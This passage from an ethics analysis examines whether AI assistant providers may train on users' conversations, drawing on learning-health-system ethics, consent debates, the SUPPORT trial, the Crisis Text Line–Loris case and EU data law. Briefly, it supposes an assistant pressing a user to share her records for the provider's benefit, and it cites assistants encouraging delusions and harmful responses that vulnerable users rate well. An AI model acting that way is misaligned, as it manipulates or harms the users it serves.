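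A provider could argue that its service is the "particular setting". Sparrow and colleagues find this kind of argument more plausible when a system learns from one hospital's patients to improve care at that hospital. The argument is weaker for an assistant that serves hundreds of millions of people in every kind of dispute, sometimes on opposite sides. Patients on a ward all want fewer infections, but tenants don't want landlords to bargain better. A lesson is closer to quality improvement when it corrects a fault for the same kind of user as the one who revealed it.

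| Use of users' records | Closest category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memory for one user | Practice | Only that user's service changes |
| Finding and fixing errors, such as false reports that a booking succeeded | Quality improvement | It repairs the service for people who depend on the same function |
| Training a general model on past conversations | Research in its purpose, though it changes nothing during the original task | The lessons mainly serve other people and other tasks |
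| Randomly assigning approaches to live disputes | Research | The provider shapes a user's task in order to learn |
| Experiments on how users think or feel | Research | The aim is knowledge about people in general |

Whether an activity counts as research or as part of the service doesn't determine how much protection users need. Randomly testing two colours for a button has the form of research but hardly needs a committee's review. A quality-improvement project that changes how an assistant answers suicidal users may need careful review before anyone tries it.

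For a privately funded provider in the United States, the choice of label currently makes little difference under federal law, but it matters more ethically. A provider that accepts the research label for its live tests can't defend them by saying that the assistant was only doing its job. It also has to consider who bears the burdens of the research. The *Belmont Report* describes how, in the 19th and early 20th centuries, poor patients on public wards served as research subjects while private patients got most of the benefit. The stakes are usually far lower with assistants, but the two-tiered system that King and colleagues found is similar in structure, because business customers can use models trained on consumers' conversations while keeping their own out of training.

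Full research review would still miss the harm that pooled learning did in Ana's second rent negotiation. Resnik and colleagues point out that, under the Common Rule, boards are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board reviewing a study of how tenants bargain could check how the researchers treated each tenant and protected the data, but it would not count the extra $480 a year that Ana later pays to a landlord whose assistant uses the results. Resnik and colleagues report that some researchers and bioethicists think this restriction unnecessarily narrows boards' responsibilities.

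## Do users owe the assistant their data, as patients may owe a learning health system?

Ana can turn off the training setting and keep using an assistant that learned how to win refunds from the conversations of people who left it on. Similarly, most of the treatments patients get depend on what doctors learned from earlier patients. In 2013, Ruth Faden and five colleagues argued that patients owe something in return. If their argument also holds for assistants, Ana is engaging in a kind of free-riding when she opts out, and a provider that trains on conversations by default is only collecting what its users owe.

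### Seven obligations

Faden and colleagues began with the failings of American health care. They cited estimates that medical mistakes killed several hundred thousand people a year and that adults got only about half of the treatments recommended for them. Concerns about research ethics review had almost stopped the spread of a very successful project that prevented bloodstream infections in intensive care. Few people had raised similar concerns about the roughly 30,000 Americans who died unnecessarily of these infections each year.

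Their category of "learning activity" covers clinical trials, quality improvement and even hospital management. They judge all of it by seven obligations. Six fall on those who run or pay for care: to respect patients' rights and dignity, respect clinicians' judgment, give each patient optimal care, avoid imposing nonclinical risks such as a loss of privacy, address unjust inequalities, and carry out learning that improves care. The seventh falls on patients, who must contribute to that learning. The obligations have no fixed order of priority, so conflicts between them have to be settled case by case.

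To apply the obligation of optimal care, a reviewer compares how patients can expect to fare with and without the learning activity. A computer prompt that makes doctors double-check a dose may leave patients better off. A trial of the first drug of its kind may leave them worse off, and a study of existing records usually makes no difference to them. Trying the less promising approach on Ana's phone bill falls slightly short of this obligation, but training on her finished conversation does not.

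Faden and colleagues give autonomy less weight than many bioethicists do. They think it matters most in decisions that affect the course of someone's life. Few patients care how often a hospital repeats a simple laboratory test, so a hospital could study such things without asking each patient. They also give less weight to doctors' judgment where evidence is thin, as in the choice of a first drug for high blood pressure.

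### Common purpose and reciprocity

One of the two grounds for the patients' obligation is a norm of common purpose, which Faden and colleagues compare to John Rawls's principle of the common good. Everyone has an interest in a health system that provides good, affordable care. Nobody can achieve that alone, and the system can't learn efficiently unless nearly everyone takes part.

The other ground is reciprocity. Patients benefit from what earlier patients contributed, so they should return a benefit in proportion. Faden and colleagues don't think a patient can do this by paying her bills or taxes, because money does not supply the information that doctors need.

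They limit what patients owe. Patients probably have to accept reviews of their de-identified records, inclusion in a registry and interviews about their care, if the project is reasonably likely to improve care and keeps the data secure. They don't have to join a randomised trial of a new device, and researchers need their informed consent to enrol them. The health system must also tell patients that it is always learning, publicise its projects and results, and ask for consent whenever a project might make someone's care worse or more burdensome. A provider that followed these rules would have to ask Ana before testing a new approach on her phone bill, even though her expected loss is only $3.60.

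Robert Steel later objected that this obligation covers only minimal-risk research, and defended compulsory participation in some riskier studies. Faden and Kass (2022) replied in *Learning Health Care and the Obligation to Participate in Research* that the relevant question is how much risk and burden a project adds to ordinary care. They also consider whether the project involves choices that patients care about. Ana could therefore object to training on her rent limit even if nobody could extract the figure from the model.

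The 2013 framework makes taking part in routine learning a condition of being a patient in a learning health system. According to *Setting Risk Limits and Ensuring Fairness in Learning Health Care*, earlier commentators had accepted such conditions only when the research added minimal risk. A patient who dislikes the condition can look for another hospital, but that is little help if every hospital adopts it. Users would face the same difficulty if every AI provider made training on user data a condition of service.

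### Objections to the duty

Solomon and Bonham's *Ethical Oversight of Learning Health Care Systems* includes the framework and several commentaries, one of them by Emily Largent, Franklin Miller and Steven Joffe. Joffe told Relias Media that he too wanted to stop asking whether an activity is research, but he would make consent depend on the activity's risks and on when its benefits arrive. He thinks a general notice may be enough if patients benefit immediately and risk very little. If the risks are substantial and the benefits distant and speculative, patients should almost always give individual consent, and a publicly accountable body should review the project first. Pooled learning falls in between, because the risk to each user is usually small but most of the benefit goes to other people later. Joffe also wants patients and families to have a part in governance, which none of the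 seven obligations requires.

Brody and Miller add in *The Research-Clinical Practice Distinction, Learning Health Systems, and Relationships* that some arguments for abandoning the distinction between research and treatment resemble mistakes people made before the *Belmont Report*. Their concern about trust applies strongly to a duty to contribute, because a patient who depends on her doctor will find it hard to refuse a request when reminded of what she owes. If Ana's assistant urged her to share her record for the good of others, it would be arguing for the provider when it was supposed to be working for her. Faden and colleagues would not allow her service to be made worse without her consent, but that does not protect her from this pressure.

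*Learning to Regulate Learning Healthcare Systems* (2019) objects that "learning activity" is too broad a category. It includes randomised trials, studies that only observe patients, and ordinary care. The trials need full ethics review and consent, the observational studies may need consent but only a shorter review, and ordinary care may need no committee review. Faden and colleagues could accept this, since they left the detailed rules for later work. But it means a general duty to support learning leaves largely unspecified what a patient has to accept.

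In a *BMJ* debate, other critics, Weijer, Goldstein and Edwards, agree that timely trials are a social priority but reject any enforceable duty to join them. Their opponents also reject compulsion, arguing that doctors should routinely take part in trials and that patients should expect to be invited. Even if Ana had a similar duty, it would more clearly support asking for her record than taking it by default.

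Most Americans do not seem to believe they have this duty. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *New Article Describes the Public’s Beliefs Regarding Responsibility to Participate in Research* (2019) reports that most of the nearly 3,000 people in a national survey felt no personal responsibility to take part in research. They could be wrong, but a system that needs nearly everyone's participation can't easily ignore their view. Many may still be willing to help. *Challenges in the Ethics and Implementation of Learning Health Care Systems* (Califf, Faden and colleagues, 2023) states that the vast majority of Americans want their health data used to advance knowledge.

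*Why There Is No Obligation to Participate in Clinical Research* (2017) argues that talk of a duty discourages people from fixing the serious problems in medical research. A provider that believes users owe it their records would similarly have less reason to earn their trust.

### Rescue and small risks

Chan and Harris (2008), in *Free Riders and Pious Sons*, base a duty to take part in research on both fairness and rescue. They argue that people should prevent serious harm to others when the burden on themselves is reasonable, and that taking part in research is one way to do this.

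Müller (2022), in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development*, doubts that the duty to rescue extends to sharing health records for medical AI. Under the usual rule, a person must rescue someone if she is on the scene, she can help, nobody else is better placed, and she would not have to sacrifice anything equally important. Sharing a record doesn't fit this rule, because the rescue happens later and someone else carries it out, perhaps with a tool that thousands of records helped to build. Society may have a duty to develop such tools, but a citizen could do her part by paying taxes or giving blood. Chan and Harris would answer that helping in other ways does not remove this duty. In their example, someone who misses a research appointment to save a drowning child should still go the next day.

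Supporters of a duty to share health records also argue that sharing puts people at very little risk. One estimate that Müller discusses put an American's risk of having their health data breached at about 0.02%, compared with 0.7% for a traffic injury. Müller replies that such averages don't show who is most at risk or how bad the harm would be. For an assistant, an estimate of breach risk would also leave out the harm to tenants whose landlords learn from the pooled data, since that harm requires no breach.

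### Respect and public control

Kass and Faden later complained that research ethics had reduced respect for patients almost entirely to informed consent. According to *Genomic testing in healthcare*, they hold that a learning health system also owes patients engagement about what it is studying, transparency about those activities, and accountability for using the results to improve care. An AI provider could meet the duty of accountability by reporting which faults it had found in users' conversations and whether it had fixed them. Without this information, users can hardly judge whether they should contribute more data.

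*Learning to Regulate Learning Healthcare Systems* proposes stronger public control. It compares some learning in health care to public health surveillance, the continuous collection of data about disease so that authorities can act on it. Surveillance is usually mandatory and goes ahead without individual consent or prior ethics review. The paper would allow the same for learning from health records, such as tracking the safety of new drugs, if the activity meets three conditions:

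- It covers the whole health system or everyone with a certain condition, without singling out a particular group.
- It is open to public scrutiny, for example through patients' representatives or a page where each patient can see which projects used her data.
- A state body runs it or works with whoever does.

A similar scheme for assistants could require every provider to report serious failures, such as encouraging a user's delusions, to a public agency. Users could not opt out of these reports, but they could see how the agency used them. Training an assistant to negotiate rent better would not qualify for this scheme, since a company would do it for its own purposes.

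The proposal depends on a trustworthy state and an almost negligible risk to individuals. Müller warns that a later government could misuse a comprehensive health database to persecute people. A store of everyone's conversations with their assistants would be even more dangerous, so the agency should receive reports of failures but not collect the full conversations.

### The seven obligations applied to an assistant

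| Obligation in health care | Version for an assistant | Where the translation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Respect patients' rights and dignity | Ask users before learning from choices or facts they care about | Mostly holds, but the provider may not know that a rent limit matters more to Ana than a tracking number |
| Respect clinicians' judgment | Let the assistant act on its best estimate for this user | Fails, because the provider trains the assistant and no independent professional can object |
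| Give each patient optimal care | Do each task as well as if nobody wanted to learn from it | Holds for live tests, but gives no guidance on training after the task |
| Avoid nonclinical risks and burdens | Protect users' privacy, money and reputation | Works less well, because saving money may be the task itself, and pooled lessons can hurt people who shared nothing |
| Address unjust inequalities | Direct learning towards the users the assistant serves worst | Holds in part, but there is less agreement on what a company owes its customers than on what a health system owes its patients |
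| Carry out learning that improves care | Look for failures and fix them | Holds for safety, but nobody has a professional duty to build a more profitable product |
| Contribute to the common purpose | Share some records | Fails where users want opposite things |

### Does the duty to contribute carry over?

Patients share a purpose because one rarely loses anything when another recovers. People disputing phone bills also share a purpose, since they all want faster refunds. A tenant and her landlord don't share one when they negotiate rent, so common purpose can't oblige her to contribute data from that negotiation.

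Assistant providers may be better than hospitals at returning benefits to the people who contributed data. Califf and colleagues found that only a handful of US institutions were doing this kind of learning, on a small scale, and that very few had any way to ensure that care changed as a result. An assistant's provider can release an improved model to everyone at once.

Müller describes a proposal that groups missing from medical data have a special duty to share theirs, because AI will otherwise serve them badly. If users of assistants had the same duty, it would fall most heavily on people like the ten users with unusual leases, who might gain nothing from sharing. Müller also points out that missing data is only one of many causes of bias in medical AI.

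Even in medicine, people who contribute data have little influence. *Patients' roles in governance of learning* (Grob, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 99 patient and employee leaders in 16 learning health systems, who broadly agreed that shared governance was still a work in progress. Smaller projects can involve contributors more. *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* (Maris, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2026) describes two workshops for a Dutch project that uses patients' records to study kidney injuries caused by drugs. Patients, clinicians and developers discussed the values at stake and drew up action points for the technology.

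Müller would replace the duty with a shared responsibility, under which citizens discuss which projects deserve their data. Someone could then act responsibly by sharing her records with a project that models a pandemic and refusing one that seems unimportant or dangerous. Ana has no comparable say. She can share her phone bill and withhold her rent negotiation only if she remembers to use a temporary or incognito chat for the negotiation.

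If Ana pays for her assistant, she might think she has already done her part. Iain Brassington argued similarly that people who pay for medical research through taxes or insurance are not free-riding. Chan and Harris reply that someone who pays 50p for a £10 ride still takes more than her share. Research may also need participants whom money alone cannot provide.

This reply is weaker for a commercial assistant. The provider sets the price, so it can charge enough to cover the cost of improving the product, including buying records from people willing to sell them. Chan and Harris accept that an adequate payment might be enough if fairness were the only ground for the duty. But they also appeal to a duty of rescue. If everyone on a beach has paid for a lifeguard and he abandons his post, the bathers must still try to save a drowning swimmer. Similarly, if Ana saw her assistant encourage someone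 to stop taking essential medicine, her subscription would not excuse her from reporting it.

A user on a free plan may owe more than a paying user does, but her data could also simply be what she trades for the service. The provider should then present it as a trade, which she can compare with other companies' terms, and not as a moral debt.

The company's profits don't settle whether users owe their data, either. Faden and colleagues expect private hospitals and drug companies, which may profit from patients' contributions, to take part in learning too. However, they justify the patients' duty by its contribution to a just and affordable health system. Müller notes that high prices and intellectual property can keep the benefits from the people who supplied the data. Califf and colleagues leave open how the ethics should change when insurers, data brokers and app makers, most of which never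 treat patients, do much of the learning.

A provider of assistants has a better claim to users' data than a data broker does, because it serves the people it learns from. But if it is unfair to benefit from pooled data without contributing, a large landlord whose business account keeps his records out of training is a worse free-rider than Ana.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is a US charity whose trained volunteers text with people in crisis, including some who are thinking of suicide. It used the messages to improve its own service. In a 2015 talk, its co-founder Nancy Lublin said that when someone texted "mg" and "rubber band", the software flagged probable substance abuse and showed the counsellor three nearby drug clinics.

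The charity also let academics study anonymised messages. A 2019 paper, written largely by members of its data ethics committee, set out guidelines that required researchers to get approval from a review board. Separately, the charity licensed data to Loris, a for-profit company it had launched, to train AI for customer service conversations.

People who texted Crisis Text Line received a link to its terms of service. Eysenbach (2025), in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, quotes danah boyd, a former chair of the charity's board, who acknowledged that the terms might contractually permit research but said that "no one would read it". According to Eysenbach, the charity had said it would never share the data with commercial entities.

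In an open letter in November 2021, Tim Reierson, a former volunteer, objected to treating a link to the terms as consent and argued that the charity had a financial interest in presenting its data as ethically sourced. *Politico* reported on the Loris arrangement on 28 January 2022. The report caused widespread anger, and Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, demanded that the arrangement stop. The charity ended it on 31 January and asked Loris to delete the data.

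Defenders mostly focused on the academic research. boyd wrote that the charity lacked the staff to answer all its own questions, and that outside researchers could improve counsellors' training and help people who texted later. Eysenbach, who edits the journal that published the 2019 guidelines, points out that review boards often waive consent for de-identified data, and praises the charity for setting up an independent committee. The committee apparently had no say in the Loris decision. Eysenbach treats that decision as a separate matter and suggests that the charity's main mistake may have been ruling out commercial sharing and then changing course.

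Under Faden and colleagues' framework, the suggestions to counsellors are the easiest use to defend, because people who text a crisis line all want good counselling and the lessons go back into the same service. The case for the academic research is similar but weaker, provided the results reach the people who answer the messages. Licensing the data to Loris falls outside the framework because the data is used to improve customer service rather than health care. Even if patients have a duty to contribute, that duty gives no reason to think that texters owed Loris anything.

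People in crisis had not knowingly donated their messages to raise money for the charity, even if income from Loris might have paid for more counselling. Removing their names doesn't answer this objection, which is about what the charity used their words for. The same objection applies when a provider sells landlords the skill it learned from tenants.

### Rare dangers and rent negotiations

A duty to contribute data is most convincing when the provider is looking for rare and serious failures. Suppose an assistant encourages a dangerous delusion in one of every 10,000 conversations. The provider would have to examine about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If the people affected are only a fifth as likely as others to share their records, it would need about 150,000. User ratings might not reveal these failures, because in the experiment by Williams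 and colleagues, susceptible users gave favorable ratings to responses that harmed them. Paid testers might not find them either, since they may never behave like those users. A user who withholds her conversations from such a search gains little and may leave others in danger.

But this supports only safety checks, which OpenAI and Anthropic already allow themselves to run regardless of a user's training setting. So Ana can opt out of training without evading that duty, and she can report any dangerous failure she finds herself.

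The case against a duty to share data is strongest in rent negotiations, because reciprocity can't require Ana to give her data to a pool that costs her $480 a year.

Insisting on a duty to share data could also make people less open. In 2013, England's National Health Service launched care.data to collect family doctors' records in a central database for research, planning and commercial use. Patients could opt out, but the NHS did not explain clearly how. Müller reports that a significant number avoided seeking medical help or stopped telling their doctors relevant facts, and the NHS paused the project after about a year. A tenant who expected her rent limit to be pooled with other users' data might keep it from her own assistant, which would then have to negotiate without it.

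## What form of consent is enough?

If Ana has no obligation to let the provider learn from her rent negotiation, the provider needs some kind of permission. It could send her a detailed request before each use, or rely on a setting that is on by default. Medical researchers have tried most of the possibilities in between, usually because a stricter form of consent was making useful studies slow, expensive or unrepresentative.

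### From a signed form to no request at all

Under specific informed consent, a researcher explains one study's purpose, risks and alternatives, and the patient agrees to that study before it begins. The patient keeps close control, since researchers can't use her agreement for anything else. But each request takes staff time, and the forms are often too long to read. If a provider retrained its assistant every month and asked Ana each time, she would soon click "yes" without looking.

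Broad consent covers a whole class of studies that nobody has designed yet. Researchers use it mostly for stored blood samples and medical records. Since 2018, the US Common Rule has allowed it for material that identifies people. Under the rule, if a patient refuses, a review board can't later waive consent and let researchers use her material anyway. ChatGPT's opt-out is weaker, because a thumbs-up can put a conversation back into training after the user has refused. The drawback of broad consent is that people agree to uses they can't picture. Ana might agree to "improving the service" with refunds in mind, and the provider could then use her record to improve her landlord's assistant.

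In 2014, Scott Kim and Franklin Miller proposed integrated consent for trials that compare treatments doctors already use. During an ordinary appointment, the doctor describes the two treatments, explains that nobody knows which is better for this patient, asks whether he would accept one chosen at random, and notes his answer in his medical record. He signs no separate form, but he still has to agree, knowing that his treatment will be chosen by chance.

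An assistant could ask for consent more easily than a doctor, because it could put the question to Ana in two sentences when her phone bill came up. But it would be asking on its provider's behalf. A doctor can advise a particular patient to stay out of a trial, and Ana would need an assistant that was just as free to advise her to refuse.

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy Kass argued in the same year that some low-risk comparisons of common treatments don't need even this much. A health system could tell its patients that such studies are under way and leave out anyone who objects. It would then learn from nearly all of them without interrupting their care. Patients who miss the notice or don't understand it lose out. Faden, Beauchamp and Kass also assume that the system already meets its other obligations to patients, so a company that adopts only the notice and the opt-out is following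 only the least demanding part of their proposal.

Finally, a review board can waive consent altogether. According to *Waived Consent in Perinatal/Neonatal Research*, the first requirement under US rules is that the study pose no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or in routine examinations. The bill test would probably meet this requirement, since people routinely lose more than $3.60, but a test of how an assistant answers suicidal users would not.

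A waiver keeps the data complete, but patients may never learn that they took part. Califf and colleagues describe the awkward case in which researchers discover something a patient needs to know about her health, but she has no idea anyone was studying her. A provider could be in the same position if it searched old conversations and found that its assistant had given someone dangerous advice.

Any form of consent that lets people stay out can distort what researchers learn. *Cerebral near-infrared spectroscopy monitoring versus treatment as usual for extremely preterm infants*, a trial plan, notes that meaningful consent is hard to get from parents in the first hours after birth. Requiring it can narrow the group of babies studied so much that the results no longer apply to the rest. The trial therefore let hospitals seek approval for an opt-out, or for deferred consent, in which researchers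 ask the parents later.

The bill test could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that with a formal notice, users who have written proof win 70% of disputes and users who don't win 50%. If half of all users have proof, the notice's success rate across all users is 60%. But if 80% of the people who agree to the test have proof, the provider will measure 66%. If the usual approach wins 62% of disputes for both groups, the provider will then switch everyone to the formal notice, and users will get 20,000 fewer refunds per million users. The provider could correct for this if it recorded who had proof, but not for differences it didn't record.

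### The SUPPORT trial

Disagreement about consent for ordinary treatments became a public quarrel in 2013 over SUPPORT, a US trial in 1,316 extremely premature babies. Such babies often need extra oxygen. Too much can damage their eyes and blind them, and too little can kill them, so doctors aim for a range of oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's oxygen-carrying capacity that is in use. The trial randomly assigned each baby to a target of 85–89% or 91–95%.

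The investigators reported in 2010 that 19.9% of the babies in the lower range had died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% in the higher range. Among the survivors, severe eye disease was about half as common in the lower range, at 8.6% against 17.9%.

The federal Office for Human Research Protections investigated after parents complained, according to *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials*. In 2013 it found that the consent process had failed to describe "reasonably foreseeable risks", including blindness and death.

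The investigators' defenders included the heads of government funding agencies, many bioethicists and the editor of the journal that had published the results. They argued that every baby received oxygen within the range doctors already used, so joining the trial added no foreseeable risk. *Comparative effectiveness research* reports the related argument that earlier evidence had shown no difference in survival within that range. Some people thought the trial should have qualified for a waiver of consent.

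Cortés-Puch, Wesley and colleagues (2016), in *Usual Care and Informed Consent in Clinical Trials of Oxygen Management*, checked whether the lower range was usual care. Two of them worked for Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, but their evidence came from published studies. In a study of 14 intensive care units, every unit set its maximum at 92% or above, whereas the maximum for the trial's lower group was 89%. Units that allowed a low minimum also allowed a high maximum, and their staff kept babies towards the top of the range. In four similar trials, babies assigned to the low range spent almost twice as long below their minimum as babies receiving usual care in units with similar minimums.

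The team also obtained 22 of SUPPORT's consent forms. Twenty described the oxygen ranges, directly or by implication, as standard care, usual care or an approach that some units preferred. Eleven told parents that there was no predictable increase in risk. None disclosed that the lower range was experimental.

The defenders were right that parents needed to know what the trial added to the risks their baby already faced. But the trial replaced a doctor's adjustments with one of two fixed targets, which was a change even if both targets lay within familiar limits. The trial's main outcome combined death with severe eye disease, so it is hard to see how the forms could leave out either. Parents might well have had a view about trading one risk against the other.

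A provider could make the same mistake with rents. Suppose its assistant normally makes opening offers 2% to 10% below the asking rent, with the lower offers going to landlords whose prospective tenants can easily move. If the provider ran a test that assigned each tenant 2% or 10% at random, a tenant who couldn't risk losing her flat might open at 10% below, which the assistant would never have chosen for her. The provider might still honestly describe both figures as normal practice, because the assistant already uses them.

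### What people accept

Patients seem to want to be asked for permission, but not to care much whether they give it in writing. In a survey of US adults that Mildred Cho and colleagues published in 2015, most wanted to give permission even for research on standard treatments. Most would also accept a spoken request or a general notice if written consent would make the research too difficult.

People can judge an experiment more harshly than the policies it compares. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants across nine areas of life. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to remind doctors how to prevent deadly infections. Some participants read that he put the reminder on posters, some that he put it on badges, and some that he randomly assigned patients to doctors with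 one or the other. People often approved of using either reminder for everyone but disapproved of the experiment.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. If 5% of people dislike one policy and a different 5% dislike the other, 10% will dislike an experiment that includes both, even if nobody minds experiments as such. Because each participant had rated only one policy, they estimated how the same person would have rated both. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, people rated the experiment 3.48 on average and their less-preferred policy an estimated 3.44, so they did not rate the experiment below the policy they liked less.

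They had a different complaint about the other two scenarios. In one, it was only in the experiment that the hospital director had two life-saving reminders available and withheld one from each patient for no stated reason. In the other, the doctor who tested two blood pressure drugs seemed unsure what he was doing and might have been running an unapproved trial, while the doctor who simply prescribed one of them did not give that impression.

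The original team then had the same people judge both policies and the experiment. *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) reports five further studies, which found that people could still object to an experiment when they approved of both policies in it. This answers the statistical criticism but, as Dietvorst and colleagues had predicted, doesn't fully answer the one about wording. Some people probably do dislike experiments in themselves, but it's uncertain how many.

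Their dislike can do harm if it leads a provider to release changes without testing them. In the bill example, an untested release had a far larger expected loss than a test. Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking them to help find out. That would be a good way to ask Ana when the assistant's estimates for her are close. It would be untrue in the original bill test, because the provider already expected the new approach to do slightly worse.

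Users can't object to tests they have never heard of. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media platforms don't ask users to consent to product tests, and that users rarely know the tests are happening. It suggests telling users about a test afterwards if telling them beforehand would spoil the result.

Users' knowledge of training is also patchy. Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, recounts that users of X mostly learned from a viral post that the company was training Grok on their tweets by default. Meta had hidden its objection form for Facebook and Instagram so well that people published step-by-step guides to finding it. In 2025, the privacy campaign group noyb commissioned a survey of Meta users in Germany, and only 7% wanted the company to use their personal data for AI. noyb was campaigning against the training, and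 people may allow things they don't actively want, but the result makes it risky to treat silence as approval.

Defaults can decide whether people consent. In a 2003 experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they had to opt out, 82% stayed in, close to the 79% who agreed when the question had no preset answer. The same may not hold for AI training, but a provider could find out by showing a random group of new users the question with neither answer selected. If 80% of users left a preset switch on but only 40% of the group with no preset answer said yes, leaving the switch on would mostly reflect inattention.

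### The law in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is one such basis. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A person has to do something to give it, so a setting that is on by default doesn't count. She must also be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it.

Another basis is legitimate interests, which requires no agreement from the user. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of European privacy regulators, explained how this applies to AI in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The company must pass three tests:

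- It must have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a conversational agent to help users can qualify.
- It must need the data for that purpose and have no less intrusive way to achieve it.
- The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

Ana's provider would easily pass the test of interest, but its need for the data is more doubtful. If it can learn how to contest a bill from a procedure stripped of personal details, it will struggle to justify training on her whole inbox. The balance depends partly on what people can reasonably expect, given their relationship with the company, the setting in which they disclosed the information and the model's possible later uses. Ana might expect her assistant to get better at negotiating her rent, but she is unlikely to expect it to get better at negotiating for her landlord.

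In 2025 a consumer organisation asked a German court, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's interactions with its AI. Meta relied on what the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes as an economic interest in developing and marketing a new AI product. The court refused the request on 23 May. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, it found that Meta had a legitimate purpose and needed large amounts of data, and that with protective measures in place, Meta's interests outweighed those of users. Meta therefore didn't need users' consent.

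The Cologne decision was a preliminary assessment in urgent proceedings, so it settles less than companies might hope. In August, a court in Schleswig-Holstein dismissed a similar application because the matter was not urgent enough. Pesch, a law professor, criticises the Cologne court for relying on informal statements from a Meta manager and on a one-page press release that the Irish regulator issued the night before the hearing. Digital Policy Alert lists Hamburg's regulator among those who thought the training could be lawful, but two people who attended the hearing told Pesch that the regulator had voiced serious concerns there. It is also easier to justify using a public post than a tenant's confidential instructions to her assistant.

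Unlawful training may have limited consequences for the finished model. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. If a company trains a model unlawfully but the result is anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to running it, as long as running it involves no personal data. Regulators can still act against the original breach, but a provider could lawfully keep using the lesson that 85% of tenants will accept a higher rent, because that lesson is anonymous in this sense.

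The EU is considering whether to write AI training into the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, with an article confirming legitimate interests as a basis for developing and running AI. The Council, which represents the member states, changed its position more than once. Its April 2026 draft rejected the article, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. By May, a new draft again suggested that AI companies could rely on legitimate interests, according to Tar and Newman (2026) in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*. In September, the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) complained that the draft said this only in a recital, an explanatory passage without the force of an article.

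On 21 October, the Council agreed on a position that puts the rule back into an article, now numbered 88bis. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Companies could train on personal data without consent, and people would have a right to object. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that sensitive data such as health information could be present only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs.

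Critics and reporters read the article differently. noyb's *AI* calls it "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would in effect override people's rights automatically, and that the law already contains the safeguards it offers. KIberblick reads it as leaving the balancing test in place. The article is not yet law. Parliament must settle its position before it can negotiate with the Council and the Commission. It expects to do so in February 2027, but Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found its political groups still far apart in early October.

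If the Council's version passes, European law will come close to notice with opt-out. Faden, Beauchamp and Kass defended that arrangement for low-risk studies in a health system with duties to its patients. The Council would allow it for companies that have no such duties and may be training models for any purpose.

### Other people's messages

Ana's record contains her landlord's offers, the clerk's replies and facts about her son. She can consent for herself and, as a parent, usually for her son, but not for the landlord. Doctors face a mild version of this problem when a patient mentions that her mother had breast cancer. They write it down without asking the mother because it matters for the patient's own care. The same reasoning justifies letting Ana's assistant read the landlord's emails, but not training on them for other people's benefit.

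Meta's rule on AI training makes it easy for one person to decide for another. According to Pesch, Meta promises not to train on private messages between friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI. A person who sends a voice message may lose that protection when the recipient asks the AI to transcribe it, and may never find out. With an agent that reads a whole inbox, a similar rule would allow training on messages from everyone who had written to the user.

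Anthropic's exclusion of raw content from connected services, unless a user copies it into the chat, better protects people like Ana's landlord. A provider could also remove their words from the chat itself, but a model would learn much less from half a negotiation than from a whole one. A provider that wants to train on both halves has to justify using the landlord's half separately. He may expect Ana to show his email to a friend or a lawyer, but not to an AI company that will use it to train a product. Noyb objects that the Council's article would extend to people who have never been an AI company's customers, and the landlord is one of them.

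### Future uses, withdrawal and the price of refusing

Nobody can list everything a general model will do with what it learns, so consent to training will always be somewhat broad. A provider could still limit that consent by saying who may benefit. Ana could let her record be used to help people dispute bills, but not in assistants for landlords. The provider would have to ask her again before using the record for anything else.

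Withdrawing consent does little about data that has already been used. Under the GDPR, withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful, and objecting to Meta's training stops only future use. Similarly, a patient who leaves a medical trial can't remove her result from a published paper. The practical answer is to give people time to change their minds before training. A provider could wait 30 days before adding a conversation to a training set, so that Ana could delete it before it was used.

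Ana also needs to be able to refuse without losing something unrelated. When OpenAI first let ChatGPT users turn off training, in 2023, the same setting also turned off their chat history. OpenAI later separated the two. Some losses are unavoidable, because an assistant can't remember a landlord's preferences if it may not store them. But a provider can save Ana's conversations without training on them, so taking away her history because she refuses training is an unnecessary penalty. Consent under that pressure would be hard to call free. A discount for people who share their records is more defensible if the provider presents it as payment and the ordinary price is fair.

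### Matching consent to the kind of learning

The right form of consent depends on what the user could lose, who gains, and whether the learning changes how the assistant handles her task.

| Kind of learning | Suitable form of consent |
|---|---|
| Saved memory for one user | A visible setting that she can turn off |
| Searching for rare, dangerous failures | Notice without an opt-out, if the provider uses the results only for safety |
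| Fixing ordinary faults, such as false booking reports | Notice with opt-out |
| Training on low-stakes tasks, such as disputed bills | Broad consent through a question with no preset answer |
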